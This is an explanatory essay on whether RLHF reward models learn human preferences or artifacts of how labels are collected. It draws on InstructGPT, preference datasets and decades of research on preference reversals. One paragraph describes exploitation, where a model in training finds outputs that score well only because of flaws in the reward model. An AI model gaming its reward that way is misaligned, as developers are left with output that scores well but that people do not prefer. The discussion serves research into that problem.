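# Whether reward models learn human preferences or artifacts of the labeling procedure

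## What does a reward model fit, and what does it assume about the people who label?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one numerical score for the answer. Developers train it on human judgments of AI answers, then use its scores in place of human judgment to pick the best of several outputs or to train another model to produce outputs that score well. The reward model is the middle part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first release of ChatGPT and is still commonly used in training AI assistants.

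*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use preferences because nobody can write a formula for a kind letter or a clear explanation, but most people can say which of two attempts they prefer. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often reward correctness directly. RLHF is still used for the rest, such as tone, tact and what to say on a contested subject. On those matters, the annotator's response is often the only evidence of which answer is better,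 so it matters a lot what that response measures.

### One label, from the screen to the trained system

In most commercial systems, outsiders cannot trace a label from the person who gave it to the reward model. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that by 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, is old but well documented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

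OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators after a screening test that measured, among other things, how closely a candidate's rankings agreed with the researchers' own. For each instruction, such as to summarize a news article, an annotator saw four to nine outputs, one at a time. The annotator rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, for instance whether it gave harmful advice. The annotator then ranked all the outputs from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

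The reward model learned from the rankings, not from the 1–7 scores. OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs, six for four outputs and 36 for nine, and dropped the ties. The training data therefore contained no judgments that two outputs were about equally good, although the labeling screen had encouraged annotators to make them. OpenAI then took a language model with 6 billion parameters, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on the pairs from about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model being trained answered some 31,000 prompts without human labels in 256,000 rounds, and the reward model used what it had learned from the rankings to score every answer, though no annotator had read any of them.

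The instructions also changed. While labeling the training data, annotators put helpfulness to the user first; in the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A careful annotator could rank the same two answers in opposite orders and be right both times, because OpenAI had asked two different questions. The harder cases are those where the question is meant to be the same and only the way it is asked differs.

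### The formats in use

The simplest labeling format is a choice between two answers. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, adds a button for a tie. In a graded comparison, the annotator also rates how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert describes a 5-point version with a tie in the middle and an 8-point version with no midpoint, so the annotator must favor one answer. Developers often reduce these grades to "A won" or "B won" before training.

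A recent graded dataset shows how much processing can separate annotators' judgments from the final label. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA on a scale from −3 to +3 without a zero. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgments closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. This could produce a zero, which no annotator could choose, and the team left such pairs out of reward-model training.

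In other formats, people rate one answer at a time. An annotator may give it 1 to 5 points, or a user may click thumbs up or down. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that earlier numbers would not anchor later ones. The team wanted to capture how strongly people felt, and noted that ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They also acknowledged that sliders require more thought, add noise, and produce ratings that are harder to compare between people.

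Converting ratings to rankings is simple arithmetic, but it assumes that people would choose the answer they rated higher if asked to pick between the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" and another named Cyril Ramaphosa but cautioned that this might have changed. The survey presents the second answer as the preferred one of a pair, although the participant had rated the answers with sliders. The difference is surely harmless for a factual question. It is less obvious that the higher-rated of two pieces of advice on a family quarrel would also have won a direct choice.

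In a follow-up, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several formats by having 530 of the PRISM participants choose among four models' opening answers, talk with all four models, rank them, rate them on 0–100 sliders, and name the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The opening choice concerned a single answer and the later measures a whole conversation, so the opening choice can't be cleanly compared with the rest. Few datasets use more than one format, and Lambert calls the design of labeling interfaces "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied the effects of small changes to them.

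### The Bradley-Terry model

Whatever the format, the usual training method turns the labels into pairs with a winner and a loser. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, supplies the link between such pairs and scores. In its original form every item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score u, and dividing top and bottom by A's strength, gives the form that reward models use:

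P(A over B) = s(u(A) − u(B)), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function s is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Nobody observes u. The reward model produces an estimate of it, r, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

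loss = −log s(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order. Direct preference optimization, which Kirk and colleagues use in PRISM-X, applies a loss of the same form to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model, so what follows also applies to it.

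These formulas depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities or losses. OpenAI therefore had to set a zero point by hand, and shifted InstructGPT's scores so that answers written by its annotators averaged 0. Adding a constant to all the scores for a single prompt also changes nothing. Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so their labels don't show whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good proof. The model infers how strongly annotators prefer an answer from how often they choose it, so an annotator who prefers A only slightly but chooses it every time produces a wide gap in scores.

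Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind this approach: each person has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and combining labels recovers the true signal when annotators differ. They consider these a fair approximation when annotators understand the criterion the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many tasks with clear differences in quality meet these conditions. In the formula, the first assumption means that u exists, and the second means that the brackets contain nothing but u.

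### A term for the procedure

One more term makes room for what the second assumption leaves out:

P(A over B under f) = s(u(A) − u(B) + d_f(A,B))

Here f is the labeling procedure, meaning everything about how someone collects the judgment, including format, wording, instructions, order, screen layout, and annotator training. The term d_f(A,B) is how strongly the procedure pushes the judgment toward A, and it is negative if the procedure favors B. The standard model omits this term, which is equivalent to setting it to zero. For sliders and other single scores, "A over B" means A received the higher score.

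Procedure invariance is the assumption that d_f is zero for all equivalent ways of asking. Theories of rational choice require only that equivalent procedures put the options in the same order, so d_f may widen or narrow the gap between two options but not reverse it. Order is also enough for best-of-n, where a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters too, because training weighs the score an answer gains against a penalty for drifting from the original model.

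Random error is variation in the labels without a consistent direction, as when a tired annotator misreads an answer or wavers between two good ones. The logistic curve already allows for this error, which shrinks when developers average many labels. A procedural artifact is a nonzero d_f, meaning a systematic part of the labels that would change if the procedure did. Suppose people value A a little more than B, by 0.5. Under a procedure where d_f is zero, A wins 62% of the time. A second procedure draws attention to something that B does well, which makes d_f −1, and A now wins 38% of the time. A reward model fitted to the second set of labels ranks B above A but reaches the same loss as one fitted to the first set, so nothing in the training run would look wrong.

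Real datasets contain candidates for d_f, but few are clear-cut. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly gave strong preferences near −2 and +2, while those from a second vendor, who judged the multilingual prompts, stayed close to the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may train its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give strong judgments. They say it is also possible that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would make the answers closer in quality, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Annotator instructions are another candidate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports that only 5.9% of annotators' written justifications mention style, and attributes this to the guidance to focus on substance. That may be right, but annotators told to disregard style also have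 a reason not to mention it.

*The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, distinguishes procedure invariance from description invariance. Description invariance means that a rational preference should not depend on how the options are described, so a treatment with 90% survival should appeal no more than the same treatment with 10% mortality. Procedure invariance means that it should not depend on how people are asked, for instance whether they choose between two gambles or put a price on each. Preference reversals are the classic evidence that the method of asking does matter. Description invariance is awkward to apply to AI answers, because an answer consists of its wording and a reader may reasonably prefer the better-worded of two texts with the same content. Procedure invariance avoids this difficulty because the texts stay the same and only the question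 changes.

### Disagreement and exploitation are different problems

Much of the research on human feedback concerns disagreement among annotators and whether a single score can adequately represent people with different values. This research addresses the third assumption listed by Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that the first two need to be checked before it, because there is little point in deciding how to combine preferences before knowing that the labels are preferences. Two people can disagree even when d_f is zero, and they can agree because the same procedure pushed both the same way. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. They all used the same interface, so neither figure can be used to measure the interface's effect. Agreement is higher still in HelpSteer3-Preference,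 partly because the team had removed outlying judgments and the pairs with the widest disagreement.

The other neighboring problem is exploitation, in which a language model in training may find outputs that score well because of a flaw in the reward model. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for the penalty on drifting too far from the starting model. Exploitation involves a mismatch between the reward model and the labels, whereas a procedural artifact is a mismatch between the labels and the preference, so a reward model that reproduced its labels perfectly would still have it. In principle, a developer could tell the two apart by showing the high-scoring output to annotators under the original procedure. If they dislike it, the system has exploited the reward model. If they like it but would reject it under another equally fair procedure, the labels were at fault.

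### The argument in four steps

The case that reward models learn artifacts of the labeling procedure is a chain, and it breaks if any one of its links does.

1. What people say they prefer depends on the procedure, even between ways of asking that ought to be equivalent. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and economics, a good part of it from experiments with gambles.
2. The same holds for judgments of AI answers. This does not follow from the first step, since comparing two concrete texts may be an easier task than pricing a bet, and where one answer is plainly better a modest push changes little.
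3. Reward models absorb the effect. A reward model reads the prompt and the answer and never sees the screen, so it can pick up only a push that goes with something in the text, such as length or a confident tone. A habit of clicking the left-hand answer looks like random error to it, provided the left-hand position was random.
4. The effect does not average out as labels accumulate, in the way that random error does.

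## Does the way of asking change what people say they prefer?

Psychologists first tested procedure invariance on gambles, because a few numbers describe a gamble completely and an experimenter can give two very different gambles the same average payout. In 1968 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein of the Oregon Research Institute reported that people chose between gambles mainly by the chance of winning, but priced them mainly by the amounts of money at stake. If so, the same person might choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down.

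### Choosing a bet and then pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets to test whether the way of asking changes stated preferences. Each pair had a safer bet, which offered a likely small win, and a long shot, which offered an unlikely large one. In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. Nobody played for real money.

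One of the pairs looked like this:

- Safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The average payout is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payout is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

A cautious person may reasonably prefer the safer bet and an adventurous one the long shot, but each should ask a higher price for the bet they would rather play. Across the experiment, students priced the safer bets 7 cents below their average payout and the long shots $3.56 above it. A student who followed those averages for this pair would ask $3.88 for the safer bet and $7.50 for the long shot. If that student also chose to play the safer bet, the choice and the prices would form a preference reversal.

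Such answers can cost the student money. Suppose he would also buy at the prices he named. A trader could sell him the long shot for $7.50, let him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and then buy the safer bet back for $3.88. The student would have agreed to every step, but he would have lost $3.62 and be left with neither bet.

Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference every time they chose the safer bet, by putting a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference is a poor explanation, because the students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. Most never used the lowest rating, "slight", and they rated the choices their prices later contradicted as strongly as the rest.

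In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay to play a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. They no longer grossly overpriced the long shots, and reversals became less common, but 46 of 66 students still made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one. Across the 49 pairs of bets, the larger the long shot's loss was compared with the safer bet's, the more students chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the losses had no such effect on prices. The size of the possible wins affected prices but not choices.

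The third experiment had only 14 students but tested each one more carefully. The students chose from each pair three times, heard their earlier answers before the last round, and played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. When they named a selling price, the wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet at the offered amount; otherwise the student played it. Students gained nothing by exaggerating their price, because it determined only whether they sold the bet, not how much they received for it. Even so, 32% of all the paired answers were predicted reversals and 5% were reversals in the opposite direction.

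### Economists try to remove the effect

Economic theory generally treats prices and choices as two expressions of one preference, so the finding conflicted with it. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to show that the finding had no bearing on economics. They listed possible explanations that would leave the theory intact, such as students not thinking hard about imaginary bets, asking high prices out of habit as sellers, or distrusting experiments run by psychologists. They paid one group of students a flat fee and had another play for money. Each student in the second group was paid for one randomly drawn decision, so that earlier winnings could not affect later answers.

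The effect persisted when students played for money. Those who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% in the flat-fee group. Students who had chosen the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 10% to 13% of the time.

Real money did not remove the effect, but it did not clearly strengthen it either, though people often cite these figures as proof that incentives make reversals worse. The students playing for money chose the safer bet in 36% of pairs, against 48% in the other group, so the 70% applies to fewer pairs. Predicted reversals made up about a quarter of all pairs in both groups.

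In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino instead of students and found reversals there too, including on bets that lose money on average.

### Are the preferences circular, or do the prices and choices disagree?

A reversal can arise in two ways. A person's choices may be circular even under a single procedure, which economists call intransitive. For example, the person may choose the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet. Or the choices may be consistent with each other but not match the prices the person gives, which is a failure of procedure invariance. The difference matters for labels because no set of scores can represent circular choices, however a developer collects them.

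Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by adding a sum of cash to each pair. Take the student who chose the safer bet but priced it at $3.88 and the long shot at $7.50. The added sum must lie between the two prices, say $5. The student now also chooses between each bet and the $5. Four patterns are possible, and each gives a different diagnosis:

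| Long shot or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Circular choices | 10% |
| $5 | $5 | Long shot priced too high | 66% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet priced too low | 6% |
| $5 | Safer bet | Both prices off | 18% |

In the most common pattern, a student asks $7.50 for the long-shot bet but chooses $5 over it when offered both. Circular choices caused only a tenth of the reversals, and prices that did not match choices caused the rest.

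The payment rule also dealt with an objection to the roulette-wheel method. The random offer in that method turns every price into a gamble, and under some consistent theories of risk, people may then state misleading prices. Tversky and colleagues instead let participants play whichever bet they had priced higher. The reversals remained even though prices now served only to rank the bets.

In this experiment, a price is "too high" if it is higher than the person's own choices imply. The design doesn't show that the choices are correct and the prices mistaken, so a researcher who trusted prices could describe the same data as a bias in choosing.

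### Why different questions bring out different attributes

Tversky and colleagues attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, the tendency to give an attribute more weight when the answer uses the same units. A price is in dollars, so people give the dollar amounts in a bet more weight when they price it than when they choose between bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that people pricing a bet start from the amount to win and adjust downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such natural starting point.

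If this explanation is right, choices and prices should disagree even when no risk is involved. Tversky and colleagues tested this by offering people delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, yet put a higher price on the later, larger one 75% of the time.

Compatibility affects the prices people state, while another mechanism, prominence, affects their choices. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described prominence in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one of their problems, about 600 people die each year in traffic accidents in Israel, and the government is considering two programs. One would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When respondents chose between them, 67% favored the program that saved more lives.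 Other respondents saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in so that the two programs were equally attractive. Someone who wrote $30 million as the cost of the larger program implied that it was too expensive at $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favored the program that saved more lives.

The larger program costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 per death prevented. Two thirds of the people who chose between the programs acted as if a life was worth more than that, while nearly everyone who filled in a number acted as if it was worth less. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic argue that people who must choose look for a reason, and that one option being better on the more important attribute is an easy reason to give. People who fill in a number have to trade one quantity against the other.

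Their contingent-weighting model puts this into a formula. If an option has two attributes with values v₁ and v₂, its worth under procedure f is

V_f = a_f × v₁ + b_f × v₂

The attribute values stay the same and the weights a and b depend on the procedure. Prominence means that the ratio of a to b, where v₁ is the more important attribute, is higher in choosing than in filling in a number. The model also gives a shape to d_f, the push that a labeling procedure adds to a comparison. If a and b are the weights in the person's underlying preference, then

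d_f(A,B) = (a_f − a) × (v₁(A) − v₁(B)) + (b_f − b) × (v₂(A) − v₂(B))

The way of asking biases choices more when the two options differ more on whatever attribute the procedure overweights, and it has no effect when the options have the same attributes. This bias therefore depends on the content of the options, unlike a habit of picking whichever option is on the left.

Psychologists disagree about whether changing weights are the right explanation. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, had students rate the attractiveness of 36 gambles from 0 to 80, name buying and selling prices for them, and compare them in pairs. The procedures produced different rankings, even in a second experiment that rewarded consistency by letting students play whichever gamble they had ranked higher. Mellers and colleagues conclude that people value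 the money and the chances the same way each time but combine them differently, roughly adding them when rating a gamble and roughly multiplying them when pricing it.

Adding chance and payoff instead of multiplying them can change the order of two of the gambles. Multiplying makes them almost equal, with a 94% chance of $3 worth $2.82 and a 5% chance of $56.70 worth $2.84. Suppose instead that a person adds, counting each dollar as one point and certainty of winning as 80 points, an invented figure. The first gamble then scores 0.94 × 80 + 3 = 78.2 and the second 0.05 × 80 + 56.7 = 60.7. The order changes even though the person cares about money as much as before.

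Mellers and colleagues also report that their own earlier tests went against contingent weighting. Both sides accept that the order of preferences changes with the procedure. Their dispute affects how one would correct for the procedure, since reweighting attributes will not undo a change of rule.

### Judging options together or alone

Pricing differs from choosing in that people answer in dollars and see one option at a time. Christopher Hsee separated these two differences in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) by asking everyone the same question and varying only whether they saw one option or both. He asked people to imagine shopping for a secondhand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Among people who saw only one, those who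 saw the first would pay an average of $24, and those who saw the second would pay $20.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mostly by its cover, and the number of entries becomes meaningful only when they can compare two. Of the classic findings, this is the closest to the difference between scoring one AI answer and choosing between two.

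In a later experiment in *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee compared seven ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup with eight ounces in a large cup that was not full. People who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for the seven ounces and $1.66 for the eight, but people who saw both offered more for the eight.

These results may not count against procedure invariance, because joint and separate evaluation may not be equivalent ways of asking. Seeing a second dictionary gives the shopper information about what dictionaries are like. A librarian who already knew the usual number of entries might give the same answer both times. The groups also consisted of different people, so the experiments show that the average order changed, but not that any one person's preference reversed.

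The objection does not settle which answer to use, though. For the dictionaries, the comparison seems more trustworthy because the shopper knows more. But a comparison can also magnify a difference that nobody would notice in use, such as a slight difference in sound between two loudspeakers when the buyer will take home only one.

### Could noise produce the reversals?

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. A person who slightly prefers the safer bet may sometimes choose the riskier one, or name a price that is a dollar too high. Because of this noise, two answers will sometimes conflict even when the person's preference is stable. If this noise explained the classic results, they would not be a problem for reward models, because random error averages out.

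Lichtenstein and Slovic included a "null model" of this kind in their 1971 paper. Each person truly prefers one bet in a pair. They pick the wrong one with probability r when choosing and price the wrong one higher with probability s, and the two errors are independent. If a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet, then

share choosing the safer bet = ½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2r)

share pricing the safer bet higher = ½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2s)

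As long as people are right more often than wrong, both 1 − 2r and 1 − 2s are positive. Noise can then pull a majority toward 50% but cannot push it past. The two shares must fall on the same side of one half, and in all three experiments they fell on opposite sides:

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 12% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 53% | 39% |
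| Selling prices, real bets | 57% | 30% |

The choices split nearly evenly, so noise could still explain the results, but only if most people preferred the long shot, priced it accurately, and chose almost at random. That explanation fits poorly with the strong preferences the students reported. It also requires choices to be much noisier than prices, and economists who have measured both generally find the opposite.

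The imbalance between the two kinds of reversal matters more than their total, because reversals in opposite directions cancel when the answers are added up. If everyone answered both questions by tossing a coin, half of all answers would be reversals, yet both procedures would show an even split. In the first experiment, predicted reversals made up 42.5% of all answers and opposite reversals 3.1%. The difference, 39.4 percentage points, is exactly the gap between the share who chose the safer bet (51.0%) and the share who priced it higher (11.6%). This gap changes what a model learns. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices would score the two bets about equally, while one fitted to the prices would put the long shot about 2 points ahead.

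An asymmetry alone still does not prove a procedural effect, because unequal noise can create one. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer the safer bet, and errors reverse 5% of choices and 30% of price rankings. Then 77% choose the safer bet and 62% price it higher, a difference of 15 points without any bias. Researchers therefore need an explicit model of the noise to estimate how large an asymmetry it would produce.

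Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, made that comparison. Their 60 participants each made 90 decisions, one of which counted for payment. They represented noise with a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which choices and stated values both vary at random around one set of preferences. Fitted to each participant, the model gave expected rates of 20.6% for predicted reversals and 20.3% for opposite reversals. When participants stated selling prices, the actual rates were 45.0% and 2.7%. Noise alone would have produced nearly as many reversals in total, but split almost evenly between the two types.

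Collins and James then had participants answer in probabilities. In one version, a participant held a gamble and stated how likely a larger prize would have to be for a swap to be worthwhile. Changing the units of the answer removed the overall asymmetry between the two kinds of reversal, which now occurred in 15.7% and 16.0% of comparisons, close to what the noise model predicted.

The balance in those averages did not hold for every pair of bets. For the pair with the smallest prizes, predicted reversals were more common than opposite ones (16.7% against 5.0%). For the pair with the largest prizes, opposite reversals were more common (35.0% against 6.7%). Answering in probabilities may therefore have its own biases, which happened to offset one another over this set of bets. Participants also made more mistakes in that format, such as valuing a lower chance of a prize above a higher chance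 of the same prize. Collins and James warn against taking agreement with choices as a sign of better judgment for these reasons.

They also estimated each participant's taste for risk and level of noise separately under each procedure. A person's noise level under one procedure partly predicted their noise level under the others, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.64, but their apparent caution under one procedure did not predict their apparent caution under another.

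Decision times give another way to tell noise from bias, since people take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016) timed 141 students' choices between bets and compared the choices with the prices the students gave. Choices that conflicted with a student's prices generally took longer than choices that agreed with them. This would be expected if most reversals occur when two bets are nearly tied and a small pricing error changes which one is priced higher. In their model, a stated price is the bet's true value plus random error, and for long shots the error has a positive average, K. The random part explains why reversals happen, and K, which is a d_f for pricing long shots, explains why most go the same way.

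If K comes from thinking in money, it should shrink when people stop stating prices. In a second experiment, with 215 students, some ranked bets in groups of six instead of pricing them. With ranking, the rate of predicted reversals fell steeply, to below the rate of opposite ones. Slow choices were still associated with reversals, so ranking had removed the bias but not the noise.

Part of the new surplus of opposite reversals could come from how Alós-Ferrer and colleagues calculate the rates, rather than from a bias in ranking. They divide predicted reversals by the number of safer-bet choices and opposite reversals by the number of long-shot choices. Since students chose the safer bet about two thirds of the time, equal numbers of each reversal would give the opposite kind about twice the rate.

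The slow choices are hard to reconcile with the 1971 finding that students felt as strongly about choices they later reversed as about the others. People may feel sure of a decision that was close, or the self-ratings may be too coarse to show the difference. If the timing evidence is more reliable, the classic experiments were likely to find reversals because most of them used bets with matching average payouts. If the options were far apart in value, an effect of the same size would change the gap between them but not which one people preferred.

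## Do people have a preference before they are asked?

A reversal shows that two of a person's answers conflict, but not which answer is wrong or whether either one reports a preference the person had before being asked. Suppose a scan has found a small spot on someone's lung, and they ask an AI model how worried they should be. One answer is cautious: such spots have many causes, and only a doctor who has seen the scan can say more. The other is frank, giving the rough odds of cancer and explaining what would happen next. Both are accurate. An annotator chooses the cautious answer when she sees them side by side, but when she scores them one at a time, she gives the frank one 6 out of 7 and the cautious one 5.

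This reversal has four possible explanations. The annotator may have had a settled preference that one of the questions distorted, or a loose preference that fits both answers. She may have formed a preference while answering, or never had one. "Artifact" means something different in each case, because an artifact is a departure from some standard, and the standard depends on the explanation.

### A settled preference that the question distorts

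Slovic opens his review with a passage by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler that compares values, in this view, to body temperature. They already exist, and people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. In the formula, u exists and d_f is the error of the instrument. If the annotator really prefers the frank answer, the artifact is in her choice, perhaps because "better safe than sorry" is an easy reason to give. If she prefers the cautious answer, the artifact is in her scores. A developer who knew the size of the error could subtract it.

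However, nobody observes u separately. Suppose many annotators' choices put the cautious answer 0.5 ahead on the Bradley-Terry scale, while their scores put the frank answer 0.5 ahead. The data show only that the two procedures differ by 1. People prefer the cautious answer if the choices are unbiased, prefer the frank one if the scores are unbiased, and are indifferent if each is off by 0.5 in opposite directions.

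The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis offers a way to find the missing reference point. As Sugden (2024) describes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the hypothesis holds that each person has coherent preferences but does not automatically act on them. On this account, unfamiliar tasks produce biased answers, but with enough incentive and experience people arrive at considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) discusses the implications for surveys that ask people to value public goods. If the hypothesis is right, preference reversals would be errors in stated preferences and would not contradict standard theory.

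Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used rationality to explain good decisions and psychology to explain only the mistakes. He compared this to a science of vision that studied only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. If choosing works similarly, the habits that cause reversals also produce people's ordinary, consistent answers, and removing those habits would not leave a pure preference.

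### Do reversals fade with practice?

Some early results supported Plott's hypothesis. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, review experiments in which participants lost money each time their prices and choices conflicted. Participants soon became consistent and stayed so on new bets, even imaginary ones with outcomes such as seeing a grizzly bear. But any consistent set of answers protects a person from such losses, whether or not it matches what they wanted. Loomes and colleagues also doubt that these experiments explain everyday behavior, since consumers are rarely charged for an inconsistency within minutes. Annotators are rarely charged for inconsistent answers either.

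In one experiment, preference reversals became less lopsided as people practiced over several rounds of an auction in which the second-lowest asking price set the market price. Loomes and colleagues point out that this could happen without anyone discovering a preference. The market price is near the low end of what sellers ask, so if sellers treat it as a hint and move toward it, their prices fall, especially for long shots, where a wide range of prices seems reasonable.

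An experiment with coffee mugs supports the suspicion that people may not have a preference before they are asked. In ten-person auctions where the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, buyers' bids rose with repetition and sellers' asking prices fell. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it instead, bids fell and asking prices rose. If repetition were helping people discover what a mug was worth to them, the auction rule should not have changed whether bids and asking prices rose or fell.

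Loomes and colleagues therefore ran auctions in which the median bid or asking price set the market price. The 175 students traded a safer bet (an 81% chance of £4) and a long shot (a 19% chance of £18) for six rounds each, both as buyers and as sellers. At the end, they chose between the two bets. The table shows how many students reversed in each direction.

| Prices from | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
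|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

Selling reversals became somewhat more balanced, but their total rose from 59 to 61. Buying reversals hardly changed. The gap between the students' buying and selling prices did narrow, so they learned something.

A defender of Plott could reply that only some mistakes in an auction cost the trader money. A student who asks £7 for a bet worth £4 to her loses nothing if the market price is £3, because she would have kept the bet anyway. The students also had only six rounds, which may be too few, and they never played the bets between rounds, so they practiced trading them without finding out what it was like to own them.

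More practice does not clearly help, though. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that some market experience removed the usual reversal, but further experience produced the opposite one. If experience were uncovering a stable preference, bids should settle once they reached it. Braga and colleagues found little evidence that people followed earlier prices, but strong evidence that people lowered their bids after a bad result. They disagree with Loomes and colleagues about the mechanism, but in both accounts people's bids respond to recent events in the auction.

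Annotation offers even less of what Plott's hypothesis requires. Annotators repeat the task many times, but they usually don't learn whether the cautious or the frank answer served a patient better. Their feedback tends to be about whether they followed the guidelines or agreed with colleagues, which teaches them how to do the job rather than what they prefer.

### A preference that leaves the answer open

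A person can have a real preference without having a precise one. A homeowner may know that she would refuse $300,000 for her house and accept $350,000, but have no firm view about the prices in between. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to measure this uncertainty and tested whether it could explain preference reversals. Their model predicted the familiar kind of reversal and also an opposite kind that apparently nobody had reported before.

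Imprecision can produce a lopsided pattern because some options have a wider range of reasonable values. Suppose a man considers any price from £2.50 to £3.50 reasonable for the safer bet, and any price from £1.50 to £8 reasonable for the long shot. If he picks a price at random from each range, he will price the long shot higher about 77% of the time, even if he is evenly torn when choosing between them. These ranges are invented, but the long shot generally has the wider range because its bigger prize keeps a high price from looking absurd.

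The annotator's scores could come about the same way. If any score from 4 to 6 seems fair to her for the cautious answer and any from 4 to 7 for the frank one, then her preference is compatible with scoring them 5 and 6, or 6 and 5. The artifact is the false precision of treating one of several acceptable responses as the only one, not an error in her choice or her scores.

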